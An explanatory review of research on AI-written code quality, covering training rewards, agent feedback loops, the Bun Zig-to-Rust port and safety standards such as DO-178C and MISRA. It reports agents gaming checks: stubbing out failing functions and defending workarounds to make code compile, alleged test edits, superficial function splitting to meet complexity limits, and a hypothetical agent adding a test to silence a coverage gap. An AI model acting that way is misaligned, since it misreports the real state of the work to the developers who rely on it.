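Dong and colleagues report no matching runs without Gagar for the larger runs behind Xiaomi's released models. The grading is also slow. Claude Opus 5, the first grader, took about 2,000 seconds per group, and the version of Xiaomi's model that replaced it takes about 600.

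Gagar also discards the groups in which every attempt passes, even though a ranking would add the most there.

### Which gains survive an independent test

*Beyond Passing Tests*, the review of research on the quality of AI-written code, covers 628 studies up to October 2026. According to the studies themselves, about three quarters of the techniques improved the quality they targeted. For more than a quarter of the techniques, the studies didn't report the effect on correctness. Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any aspect of quality other than the one they targeted. The review also lists trivial code, which Yao and colleagues got, as a known outcome of reinforcement learning on a single quality signal.

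The review then retests many kinds of techniques, including prompting, feedback loops and training. It compares them with best-of-n, a simple alternative in which an ordinary model writes several programs and a ranking formula picks one, giving weight to an analyser's findings. At equal numbers of model calls, the training techniques clearly beat best-of-n only on the issue counts from their own analysers. They show no clear advantage on complexity, two judge models' ratings or security benchmarks that run the code.

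In a separate comparison on the open model Gemma 4 31B, 51 of 66 techniques did better than a single attempt, but only one clearly beat best-of-n. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two such wins. On both Gemma models in the retest, the program chosen by best-of-n failed hidden tests more often as the number of candidates grew. The ranking formula evidently favoured programs that looked clean but didn't work.

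The review has a single author, who used Claude models to screen the studies and extract their results. A second person checked a sample and disagreed with about a fifth of the extracted effects, so the counts from the literature are approximate. The retests don't depend on those counts, but they used a model with 31 billion parameters, which is much smaller than Xiaomi's, so they don't settle whether Gagar's gains would hold up.

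*Beyond Passing Tests* warns that most quality scores come from the kinds of tool that some techniques use as feedback. The training studies above bear this out:

| Study | Quality signal in training | Quality measure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | MyPy and security detectors | The same detectors |
| Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues | Ruff | None |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Pylint | None, apart from length |
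| Han and colleagues | Rubric scored by a trained model | None |
| Cosine | Penalties for slop | Slop-Bench |
| Dong and colleagues | Five criteria, graded by a MiMo model | The same five criteria, graded by Claude Opus 5 |

Using a different judge, as Dong and colleagues did, guards against a model that has learned the quirks of one grader, but not against wrong criteria or blind spots that language models share. Two findings suggest that shared blind spots are a concern. In one benchmark that the review cites, models' readability scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. Another study found that judges changed their scores when someone renamed variables or added comments. Readability is only part of quality, and a grader that can explore a repository has more information than one that sees a snippet. Still, a few hundred verdicts from maintainers on the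 two MiMo models' patches would be more informative than another automatic score.

### Taste and its traces

Unused imports, duplicated helpers and oversized patches are signs of poor judgement. A model can learn to remove them all without getting better at choosing a design. The static rewards and most of Cosine's penalties measure only signs like these.

Gagar comes closer to rewarding taste. Its most heavily weighted criterion is whether the approach suits the problem, and if one attempt is a 300-line patch and another needs only 20 lines, the grader can compare them directly because both are in the same workspace. On the refactoring benchmark CodeTaste, GPT-5.2 seemed to propose some good designs that it would not have picked, and training on a ranking of attempts could teach a model to pick such designs more often. But the ranking can't reward a design that appears in none of the 16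 attempts, and the models that failed to simplify microGPT may have been unable to propose a simpler design.

Rewarding the traces could even make the design worse. Cosine rewards small changes, as do Dong and colleagues, and Gagar's grader marks a patch down for unrelated refactoring. Most maintainers would agree with this for a single bug fix. But the search tool in SlopCodeBench needed its file handling moved out of the main function before it could support more languages, and a grader might count that as an unrequested rewrite. An agent that always makes the smallest change will keep adding branches to the same function, which increases structural erosion. Dong and colleagues don't report how their model's code holds up over a series of changes.

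One way around this is to reward the outcome people care about. After an agent finishes a change, a second agent could attempt the next real change from the project's history, and the first agent's reward would depend on how well the second one did. None of the training studies above tests this. It would resolve some arguments that a rubric can't, such as whether the shop's `rates` parameter makes later changes easier or is just clutter.

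Success on the next change is a weak signal of code quality. In CodeThread and SWE-Maintain, starting from agent-written code lowered it by about 5 percentage points. If the next change succeeds 45 percent of the time on one patch and 40 percent on another, telling the patches apart with reasonable confidence would take nearly 800 follow-up runs on each. Training can tolerate more noise than that because errors average out over many tasks, but even one follow-up per attempt would roughly double the number of agent runs.

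In both benchmarks, much of the harm that researchers could trace came from inherited mistakes, not from awkward structure. A reward based on the next change might therefore teach agents mostly to get untested behaviour right, and little about good design. That would still be valuable, but a needless class would barely lower the reward unless the follow-up changes were large or numerous enough for structure to matter. If an agent did the follow-up work, the reward would also favour code that is easy for agents to change, whether or not a person could read it.

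## Improving agents' code without retraining them

A team that uses someone else's model can't change the training reward, but it can change the instructions the agent reads, the messages it gets while it works, and what happens to the patch before anyone merges it. In *AI should help us produce better code*, a guide chapter from March 2026, Willison argues that this is enough. He writes that "shipping worse code with agents is a *choice*," and that if agents are lowering the quality of a team's code, the team should find out which part of its process is responsible and fix it.

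### Adding GitLab to CCMenu

*Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) gives a detailed example of the faults such a process has to catch. CCMenu is a Mac application that shows in the menu bar whether a project's automated builds have succeeded. It could already read results from GitHub, and Doernenburg tried to add support for GitLab, a rival service. He used Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the editor Windsurf in the summer of 2025, and tried again some months later with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code.

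He first asked the agent to write GitLab versions of the three files that handle GitHub. The result compiled and looked reasonable, but it got one detail wrong. Both services accept some requests without an access token, so the existing code declares the token as `String?`, Swift's type for text that may be missing. The agent declared it as `String`, which must always be present. The mistake surfaced only when later code passed a token that might be missing, and the compiler refused. Doernenburg pasted the error message into Windsurf, and the agent changed the call:

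```swift
// The agent's fix, needed at every call
requestForGroupProjects(group: name, token: apiToken ?? "")

// The better fix, made once in the declaration
func requestForGroupProjects(group: String, token: String?) -> URLRequest
```

The `?? ""` supplies an empty string when there is no token. The program compiles and mostly works, but it now has two ways to represent a missing token, and every future caller has to know about the second. The better fix is to add a single question mark.

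Doernenburg found more faults of this kind. The agent proposed a cache the program didn't need, and couldn't explain why. It wrote complicated logic to handle a quirk of GitHub that GitLab doesn't have. It also built web addresses from scratch in several places instead of calling the existing functions, and often left out features such as the option to use a different address for testing. Both agents couldn't work out how to fetch users' profile pictures, so he wrote that part himself.

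Most of this code worked, and recognizing its problems required knowledge of the project. Doernenburg calls his account an anecdote and doesn't say which model made most of the mistakes. He found Sonnet 4.5's code better than Sonnet 3.5's, but still not high quality. He now uses Claude Code regularly.

### Written rules and a plan

Written rules could prevent some of these faults. For example, it is easy to add "Build web addresses with the existing functions" to the file that an agent reads at the start of each session. But rules alone had only modest effects in SlopCodeBench and in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

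How a rule is enforced may matter more than how it is worded. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using agents to translate Bun, a program he created for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. When he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced failing functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He then made it a rule that a workaround is wrong if it takes a paragraph to justify, and told the agents reviewing the code to reject violations. He reports that the habit stopped within hours.

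The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto calls a similar practice "harness engineering". Whenever an agent makes a mistake, he changes its setup so that it can't make the same mistake again, according to Elezea's *AI should help us produce better code* (2026), a comment on Willison's chapter. If reviewers keep objecting to something the rules file already forbids, an automatic check that rejects the patch will probably help more than stricter wording.

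A plan lets a developer correct a design before the agent builds on it. The evidence that plans improve code is thin. On the refactoring benchmark CodeTaste, planning first helped GPT-5.2, but its score stayed low. Doernenburg asked for plans in Windsurf but not in Claude Code, and got better code from Claude Code. Since the model also changed, this doesn't show whether the plans helped.

Sumner planned much more thoroughly. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and saved the result as a guide for the agents. The agents then translated 3 of the 1,448 files as a trial before starting on the rest. Other teams can easily run a similar trial. If the first few files all need the same correction, the plan is wrong, and changing it takes much less work than correcting every later file. A plan has also failed if it only restates the request,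 or if the patch changes parts of the project that aren't in the plan.

For open design questions, Willison suggests having agents build several quick prototypes and testing them against each other.

### Feedback after every edit

The best controlled evidence concerns automatic feedback given while the agent works. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested a plugin that measures each function an agent has just changed and adds a short message to the agent's context before its next step. When the message reports complexity, it lists every changed function with a cyclomatic complexity above 6, starting with the most complex. For example, one agent received a report that its new function `attrib` had a complexity of 18.

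The list is followed by general instructions for the agent to read the whole function, simplify nested conditions, move separate responsibilities into clearly named helpers, merge repeated branches and test the result. The agent should also avoid arbitrary one-line wrappers and put correctness first. A second kind of report, on test coverage, lists changed functions with new or edited lines that the agent's own tests never run, with a target of zero such lines.

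Chapados and colleagues compared five conditions: no message, the general instructions alone, the instructions with either report, and the instructions with both. The instructions-only condition shows how much of the effect comes from regular reminders without measurement. They tested four models on three Python benchmarks. In Commit0, agents rebuild 25 libraries from their specifications. In SWE-EVO, agents complete 35 updates across six existing projects, each bringing a project to its next release. The third benchmark was a set of 35 problems from SlopCodeBench.

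The table shows the effects on structural erosion, the share of complexity in functions above 10:

| Benchmark | Model | Effect of instructions alone | Erosion with instructions | Further effect of complexity reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.202 | 0.430 | −0.428 |
| SlopCodeBench | GLM-5.3 Flash | −0.180 | 0.530 | −0.529 |
| SlopCodeBench | Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.383 | 0.046 | −0.045 |
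| SlopCodeBench | GPT-6 Luna | −0.133 | 0.696 | −0.692 |
| Commit0 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.002 | 0.251 | −0.123 |
| Commit0 | GLM-5.3 Flash | −0.021 | 0.231 | −0.120 |
| Commit0 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.078 | 0.122 | −0.070 |
| Commit0 | GPT-6 Luna | −0.036 | 0.311 | −0.266 |

On SlopCodeBench, the complexity reports removed nearly all the remaining erosion. Agents given the reports brought at least 94 percent of the listed functions under the limit on SlopCodeBench, and between 46 and 94 percent on Commit0. Agents given only the instructions brought at most 18 percent of the functions above the limit under it.

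The effect was tiny on SWE-EVO, which is closest to ordinary work on an established codebase. Erosion in those projects started at about 0.33, and the reports lowered it by 0.003 to 0.011. The reduction was statistically significant for only two of the four models. An agent that edits a small part of a large project can't change the project's overall erosion score much.

The instructions helped more than the weak results of written rules would suggest, perhaps because the agent received them after every edit. They accounted for most of Haiku's improvement on SlopCodeBench. In no condition was the agent told the limit of 6 without its code also being measured, so it's unclear whether stating the limit in the rules file would work as well as the reports.

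No model's correctness changed detectably, but the results for single models are too imprecise to rule out losses of several points. On SlopCodeBench, complexity reports alone changed the share of hidden tests passed by an average of +0.3 points (95 percent interval, −1.2 to +1.8). With both reports, the change was −1.7 points (−3.6 to +0.1), and a second analysis of the same data found a small loss. The complexity report alone is therefore probably the better starting point for a team that wants simpler functions.

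Coverage reports were less useful. They prompted agents to test more of their code, most consistently on SlopCodeBench, but the code passed no more of the hidden tests. They didn't reduce erosion either, and on SlopCodeBench they increased it for three of the four models. This is disappointing, because many of the faults that hurt later changes in CodeThread and SWE-Maintain were in behaviour that tests had missed. One likely reason the extra tests didn't help is that an agent that misunderstands a specification writes tests with the same misunderstanding. Coverage reports can also be slow. On SlopCodeBench, rerunning the agents' tests typically took at least a third as long as the model itself.

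### Better design or smaller functions?

An agent can get under the limit and lower its erosion score by splitting functions arbitrarily, without removing any branches. Chapados and colleagues checked for this by recalculating erosion as if every function with only one caller were written inside that caller. For DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, only 9 to 14 percent of the complexity reports' effect remained on SlopCodeBench, and 17 to 28 percent on Commit0. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from splitting functions.

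Splitting code is often right, though, and this calculation undoes sensible splits along with arbitrary ones. Chapados and colleagues read the 20 largest reductions from DeepSeek and GLM and judged that 17 had divided the code into named concepts that someone could test separately. On SlopCodeBench, the same three models' programs also had 14 to 16 percent fewer branches in total, which splitting can't explain. On Commit0, only Luna's programs had noticeably fewer branches.

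The agents simplified some code, but the gains are local. A complexity limit won't flag a class that nobody needs, and it would probably miss the empty string in CCMenu, which adds at most one branch to each caller. The agents also passed about as many hidden tests at SlopCodeBench's last checkpoint with the reports as without them, so there is no evidence that the simpler code was easier to extend. Chapados and colleagues expect a benefit in much larger codebases, but they haven't tested this.

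New helpers with names like `process_part_2`, long parameter lists and a total branch count that doesn't fall all suggest that the agent is complying only superficially, by splitting functions up without simplifying the code.

### A separate simplification pass

Willison recommends giving agents the simple but tedious cleanup that developers put off, such as renaming a concept throughout a project, merging near-duplicate functions or breaking up a file of several thousand lines. He runs these jobs in the background, then merges the good pull requests, asks for changes to those that are nearly right, and discards the bad ones.

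Cleanup is also easier to check when it is kept separate from new features, because the program's behaviour should stay the same and the existing tests should pass unedited. It helps if the developer says what to change, because GPT-5.2 did far worse in CodeTaste when it had to work that out for itself. Cleaning up early also helps, since agents broke bad code more often than healthy code when they tried to improve it.

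The pass is failing if the patch edits tests to make them pass, adds a new layer without removing the old one, or fixes names but not structure. It can also fail because nobody does it. Rust's compiler rejects code that might misuse memory, except in blocks that the programmer marks `unsafe`. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI generated a week after the port, counted 13,365 such blocks and judged that about 9,300 could be removed. Seven weeks later, Sumner still reported about 13,000 uses of the keyword, though the two counts may not be exactly comparable and he planned most of this refactoring for after the release.

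### Human review

Willison's process depends on a person who judges each patch, and agents can write patches much faster than people can read them. Bun's developers continued to rely heavily on agents after the port. Lockwood (2026) counted 1,277 open PRs from the project's bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*. The backlog was growing by about 67 PRs a day, so at ten minutes per PR, keeping it level would have taken another 11 hours of review every day. By mid-August, the project had more than 5,000 open PRs, according to Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. The bot had made 15,800 commits in a month, compared with 790 by Sumner.

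Agents can do some of the reviewing. During the port, two reviewing agents examined each change without seeing the author's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume that the code was wrong. One found code that gave a library a block of memory to use later, then immediately freed that memory. The compiler had accepted this code. Even so, Sumner counts 19 regressions that got through.

Review by agents also leaves the team without anyone who knows the code. The programmer Jiacai Liu (2026) argues that a codebase nobody on the team has fully read remains a black box to its maintainers, however good its tests are. He expects them to struggle when they have to debug a serious incident.

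Willison is right that a team can refuse to merge code it hasn't properly reviewed. But reviewers' time then limits how much the team can ship, and a manager who wants the full speed of the agents may not accept that. The team can rely on tests and metrics for the problems they catch and have its reviewers focus on error handling and design. Review is failing if the backlog grows every week, if approvals arrive faster than anyone could have read the patches, or if the person who approved a module can't explain it. Any of these problems can occur while the merge rate holds steady, as it did for the developers whose output doubled.

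### The Bun port

Bun's tests made the port possible. The original program had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. In May 2026, up to 64 agents at a time translated it in 11 days, for about $165,000 at API prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The agents used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing his employer's product.

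The tests are written in TypeScript and check Bun from the outside, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. On Linux, the suite has about 60,000 tests with more than a million checks. This gave the agents a precise list of failures to fix, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely quotes Hashimoto, who thinks Fable does best on hard, focused tasks with "clear reward functions". Gergely adds that anyone repeating the exercise would need a similarly strong test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well.

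Sumner says the team didn't skip or delete any tests. According to Techzine's Dutch trade report *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, critics claim the team changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass, which could be true even if Sumner is right.

Even this suite missed some bugs. Bun keeps a table of long filenames, and the agents gave part of it a placeholder size, with a comment saying a later phase would supply the real one. This cut the table's capacity from 8.4 million names to about 270,000, and Bun crashed on real projects that exceeded that limit. A person reading the comment might well have caught the mistake.

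The port shows little about whether agents can design maintainable software, because Sumner told them to keep the old design and translate it as literally as possible. He says the new code feels very similar to the old, and that anyone who understands the Zig version can understand the Rust one. That is plausible, but a literal translation also preserves the original's faults. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) says his team had become "increasingly horrified" by Bun's code long before the port. Kelley created Zig, the language Bun abandoned, so he isn't a neutral judge either.

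Later reports mostly describe how the program behaves. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, found traces of it in his own installation. Prisma, which hosts applications on Bun, says the port handled cases that had caused memory leaks and connection failures in the old version. The public release took longer than the port. Sumner had announced version 1.4 for 7 July, but it was still not out on 17 August. The eventual release fixed more than 2,900 issues since version 1.3, by Bun's count, and *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) fixed another 202 on 4 September.

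Those totals don't show that the code is easy to maintain. A team with thousands of agent-written patches can close many issues even if its members would struggle to change the code themselves. A better test would compare how long experienced Bun developers take to make similar changes in the Zig and Rust versions, and how often those changes break something else. None of these reports measures either.

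## Checking agent-written code against safety standards

A fault in the software of a braking system or an infusion pump can injure or kill someone before anybody notices, so companies that make such products follow safety standards. These standards govern how the companies write code and what evidence they must keep about it. They prohibit some of the faults that programmers complain about in agents' code but allow others.

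### What the standards require

| Standard | Products | Levels, from most lenient to strictest | Strictest test coverage it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft | E, D, C, B, A | MC/DC, required at Level A |
| ISO 26262 | Cars | ASIL A, B, C, D | MC/DC, highly recommended at ASIL D |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial systems | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | MC/DC, highly recommended at SIL 4 |
| IEC 62304 | Medical devices | Class A, B, C | None |

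Safety standards assign software a level based on how much harm a failure could do. The letters run in opposite directions for aircraft and cars, so Level A is the strictest level for aircraft, while ASIL A is the most lenient for cars. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is a demanding measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program's logic.

Regulators rely on these standards, though they are not laws. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, accepts DO-178C as one way to get software approved. A company may propose another way, but if it chooses DO-178C, it must follow the standard in full.

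All four standards require traceability, a recorded link between what the software must do and the work that implements and tests it. DO-178C extends this link to the source code at its stricter levels. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works at AUMOVIO, a supplier of car electronics. In its example, the identifier `REQ_ENG_001` appears in the comment above a function and on the line that checks engine speed. The requirement's text, held in a separate database, limits that speed to between 800 and 6,000 rpm. A reviewer can use the identifier to find the code that implements a requirement, or the requirement that explains a piece of code.

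Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests run. The aircraft standard, DO-178C, uses the same three measures as its previous edition, DO-178B, which a NASA tutorial (2001) explains. Tests must run every statement at Levels A to C, and must also make every decision come out both true and false at Levels A and B. Level A adds MC/DC. Engineers must write these tests from the requirements, not from the code.

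At the stricter levels, someone other than the author must do many of the checks. ISO 26262 also requires the assessor to be more independent of the author as the risk rises.

None of the four standards sets a numeric limit on cyclomatic complexity. ISO 26262 calls for low complexity and leaves the manufacturer to define "low". If a company adopts McCabe's limit of 10, an agent-written function with a complexity of 18 breaks the company's rules, and someone must rewrite or justify it.

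Many companies adopt MISRA C or MISRA C++, coding standards that ban constructs that are legal in the language but easy to get wrong. In MISRA C, a mandatory rule allows no exceptions, a required rule allows documented ones, and an advisory rule is a recommendation. A clean report from a checking tool doesn't establish full compliance. Klocwork's *MISRA C:2023 enforcement* lists 221 rules, of which the tool checks 193. Static analysis cannot enforce 21 of the remaining 28.

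### A fallback that no requirement mentions

Suppose an electric car has a sensor in its battery and a pump that cools it. The sensor reports tenths of a degree, so 500 means 50 °C. If its cable comes loose, the software receives the special value `NO_SIGNAL`, which is −32,768. Two requirements apply:

- REQ-7: Convert the sensor's signal to whole degrees.
- REQ-8: If the temperature is below −40 °C or above 120 °C, run the pump at full power and warn the driver.

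A company asks an agent to implement REQ-7, and the agent adds a fallback:

```c
/* REQ-7: convert the sensor's signal to whole degrees. */
int32_t battery_temperature(int32_t signal)
{
    if (signal == NO_SIGNAL) {   /* added by the agent */
        return 0;
    }
    return signal / 10;
}
```

The new branch traces to neither requirement. REQ-7 describes a conversion, and REQ-8 belongs to a separate monitor that receives the result.

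The tests for REQ-7 send in signals such as 200 and −100 and check that the results are 20 and −10. The tests for REQ-8 send the monitor temperatures such as −41 and 121 and check that the pump starts. All of these tests pass, and none of them runs `return 0`.

If the cable comes loose while the car is moving, the function without the fallback would return −3,276, which is far out of range, so the monitor would start the pump and warn the driver. With the fallback, the monitor receives a plausible 0 °C, so the pump stays off, the driver gets no warning, and the battery may overheat. An explicit check for a missing signal would be better design than passing on −3,276, but someone has to decide what the check should do. The safest response is probably to start the pump and warn the driver, which is the opposite of what the agent's fallback does.

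Coverage analysis finds the branch because the tests never ran it. The team then has to work out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code shouldn't exist. If someone proposes "return 0 when the signal is missing" as a requirement, a safety engineer can see that it defeats REQ-8.

An agent could easily silence the warning by adding a test that sends `NO_SIGNAL` and expects 0. Coverage would reach 100 percent, but the test would not count, because a line counts as exercised only if someone has compared its behaviour with the requirement it traces to. NASA explains that people who write tests from the code tend to treat whatever the code does as correct.

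The process can still miss the fallback. At Level D, DO-178C requires tests of the high-level requirements but no structural coverage, so no one is required to examine the unused line. But a good team might find the fault before measuring coverage, by unplugging the sensor on the assembled system or testing abnormal inputs.

### What one needless condition costs

MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the pump should start if the battery is hot or the car is charging:

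```c
if (hot || charging) { start_pump(); }
```

Two tests are enough to make the decision true once and false once, for example one with a hot battery and one with a cool battery, both in a parked car. But neither test involves charging, so both would still pass if the programmer had forgotten `charging`. MC/DC requires a third test, with a cool battery in a charging car.

An agent then adds a condition that nobody requested:

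```c
if ((hot || charging) && signal_ok) { start_pump(); }
```

| Test | `hot` | `charging` | `signal_ok` | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | True | On |
| 2 | False | True | True | On |
| 3 | False | False | True | Off |
| 4 | True | False | False | Off |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in `hot`, and tests 2 and 3 only in `charging`. The team needs the new test, test 4, because it differs from test 1 only in `signal_ok`. A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, so a needless condition adds at least one. Testing every combination would take 2ⁿ tests, so the extra condition would double the number from four to eight.

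Running one more test takes little effort, but someone has to specify the right result. No requirement covers a hot battery with a missing signal, and in that case the code turns the pump off when it should probably be on. If the rest of the program guarantees that `signal_ok` is always true at this point, no test of the whole system can produce this fourth case, and the team must remove the condition or justify keeping it.

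Splitting the decision can hide the problem. Suppose the agent first stores `hot || charging` in a variable and then combines that variable with `signal_ok`. In an equivalent example from NASA, three tests satisfy MC/DC for each statement separately. For the pump, those tests are a hot battery with a signal, a charging car without a signal, and a cool car that isn't charging but has a signal. None of them shows that charging can start the pump. An agent that splits conditions to satisfy a complexity limit could therefore weaken the test evidence without changing what the program does.

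People who write safety-critical software usually keep its decisions simple. NASA counted the logical expressions in five Level A aircraft systems from 1995 and found that about 81 percent had a single condition, though two expressions had at least 36. A NASA software handbook also advises engineers to rewrite requirements, where possible, to avoid combining several conditions.

### Which quality faults break the rules

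| Fault in the code | Does it break the rules? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested fallback | Yes, where code must trace to requirements | No requirement justifies it, and it may defeat another one |
| Dead code | Yes | MISRA rules ban it, and no test can justify it |
| Needless condition | Mostly where MC/DC applies | One test has no requirement to supply its expected result |
| Very tangled function | Only above the company's own limit | The standards leave the number open |
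| Duplicated logic | Usually not | Both copies can trace to the same requirement and pass its tests |
| Needless class or wrapper | Usually not | Ordinary tests run every line of it |
| Design that is hard to extend | No | The evidence concerns the present version |

The online shop's tests run every line of the `ShippingFeeCalculator` class except the silent fallback, `fee = 5`. A coverage tool would flag that line, but not the needless class or the duplicate weight check.

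The standards are therefore strict about unplanned behaviour and lenient about clumsy structure. This matches the evidence from CodeThread, where changed error handling helped predict a later failure and the static metrics did not. But clumsy structure still costs money in regulated software. When a company changes approved aircraft software, the FAA expects it to analyse what the change affects and what needs to be verified again. Both the analysis and the repeat verification take longer when code is duplicated or tangled.

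ISO 26262 recommends defensive programming, especially at its stricter levels, and many companies require functions to check their inputs, so defensive code is not a fault in itself. Unlike the agent's `return 0`, such a check has a documented reason, and someone has decided what should happen when it fails.

### When the agent itself needs approval

Companies already use programs that write or check code, and the standards have rules for when they can trust one. Under DO-178C, a company must qualify a tool if it relies on the tool's output without fully verifying it by hand, according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). Qualification means producing evidence that the tool works reliably for that purpose. A companion document, DO-330, sets out how to do it at five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1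 is the strictest. The FAA gives the level for each use:

| How the company uses the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It checks code, and the company also drops or reduces some other check because of it | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It checks code and could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

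If people review and test an agent's code as thoroughly as they would a colleague's, the agent needs no qualification. If its code goes into a Level A system without that verification, the agent needs TQL-1 qualification, which is about as demanding as the process for Level A software. The company would have to state precisely what the agent must do and show that it does so, but no AI company can trace a language model's weights to requirements.

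The rule also covers agents that review code. If a team lets a second agent replace a required human review, that agent serves as a verification tool and needs qualification.

Part 8 of ISO 26262 leads to a similar result. The manufacturer first decides whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error or leave one undetected, as a malfunction in a coding agent clearly could. It then judges how likely later steps are to catch such an error. If it can justify high confidence that they will, the tool needs no qualification. An ordinary test suite would not justify that confidence, because existing tests often miss the lines that agents change, as Dipongkor and colleagues found.

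When later checks aren't good enough, the manufacturer can qualify the tool by pointing to successful past use, assessing how its maker developed it, testing it, or showing that its maker followed a safety standard. Each of these is hard to do for an agent. Past use is weak evidence if the provider has since replaced the model, and development is hard to assess because the provider may not disclose how it trained the model. Testing is hard because the agent may write different code each time it gets the same task, so passing a test once doesn't guarantee that it will pass again.

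DO-178B allowed companies to qualify only deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment. A company could make an agent more deterministic by freezing the model and removing the randomness from its choice of words, but the agent could still be unreliable. It might handle the battery sensor correctly in every test, then add `return 0` when an engineer rewords the request. A conventional code generator translates a restricted modelling language by fixed rules, so its maker can test each rule. An agent accepts any request in ordinary language, so its maker has no comparable list of cases to test.

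MISRA (2025) publishes separate guidelines for automatic code generation in embedded systems, the small computers inside machines. These guidelines cover code that no person reads or edits, as eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* explains, so a rule against names that confuse the letter l with the digit 1 serves no purpose there. But according to Parasoft, which sells checking tools, MISRA holds AI-written code to the same rules as human code because it lacks the guarantees of a deterministic generator.

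Agents could also write the safety evidence, such as documents arguing that a product is safe. Assessment bodies such as TÜV and UL had no formal criteria for accepting evidence generated by machine learning, according to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026). Experts would still have to review such evidence.

### How often models break MISRA rules

In 2025, no leading chatbot wrote compliant code on request. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five of them for checksum functions, which detect corrupted data, and specified full compliance with MISRA C++. He then checked the code against the 2008 edition of the rules:

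| Chatbot | Lines of code | Violations | Did it compile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 | No |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Yes |

The program with the fewest MISRA violations didn't compile. The totals are also a poor measure of how dangerous the code is, because one careless habit can produce many violations. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 came from a single line of test data. Across all five programs, 44 of the 155 violations were of one rule about converting between signed and unsigned numbers. Only 16 concerned dead code, unused variables or similar waste, so MISRA counts mostly don't measure the bloat that programmers complain about. The ranking is based on one program from each chatbot, so it is weak evidence of how the chatbots compare.

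*Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* is a larger study, with 26 tasks, four models and 20 runs per condition. It used the 2023 edition of MISRA C++ and found 23 to 29 violations per 1,000 lines. Umer's programs had between about 220 and 1,290 per 1,000 lines, but the studies used different rules and tasks, so the difference doesn't measure progress.

Giving each model short instructions on its three, five or ten most frequent types of violation reduced total violations by 44 to 83 percent. GPT-5 and o3 fell to about 4 violations per 1,000 lines. Most of the original violations were of an advisory rule against standard names for integer types, such as `int`, and a model can fix these by using another name. Some of the improvement is therefore probably cosmetic, although violations of rules not covered by the instructions also fell. In two conditions, the code passed significantly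 fewer functional tests.

A student report, *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Öztop, 2026), found a similar conflict between following the rules and working correctly. In December 2025, Öztop gave six AI tools two small tasks in C. On a simple checksum, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.3 violations of MISRA C:2012. On a harder task that involved managing memory, violations were widespread. Claude's code broke the fewest rules but often didn't work, while GPT-5.2's code always worked but broke more rules because the model added unrequested complexity.

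Many of the violations on the harder task were of the rule that a function should have a single exit, at its end. The agent's version of `battery_temperature` also breaks this rule. MISRA has since made the rule optional, according to Parasoft, which sells checking tools. Qt, which also sells them, warns that ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 still encourage similar practices. The same code can therefore have a different number of violations under different editions of the rules.

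The most revealing comparison includes human code. Zinovyeva and colleagues, who work at Amazon and AUMOVIO, had models write 822 functions from AUMOVIO's production software and compared them with the originals. Their checkers search for patterns inspired by MISRA and AUTOSAR, a standard for car software. The table gives the average number of violations per function:

| Author of the code | C, coding rules | C, architecture rules | C++, coding rules | C++, architecture rules |
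|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on selected AUMOVIO code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, prompted | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

Zinovyeva and colleagues inspected the C code and concluded that every model scored better than the engineers whose code is already in cars because the checkers rewarded redundancy. The models check every pointer and every limit inside each function. The engineers often leave out a check because another part of the program already guarantees the property. The checkers can't detect that guarantee because they search for patterns within a single function. The models' extra branches take up scarce memory and make it harder to work out how long the code can take to run.

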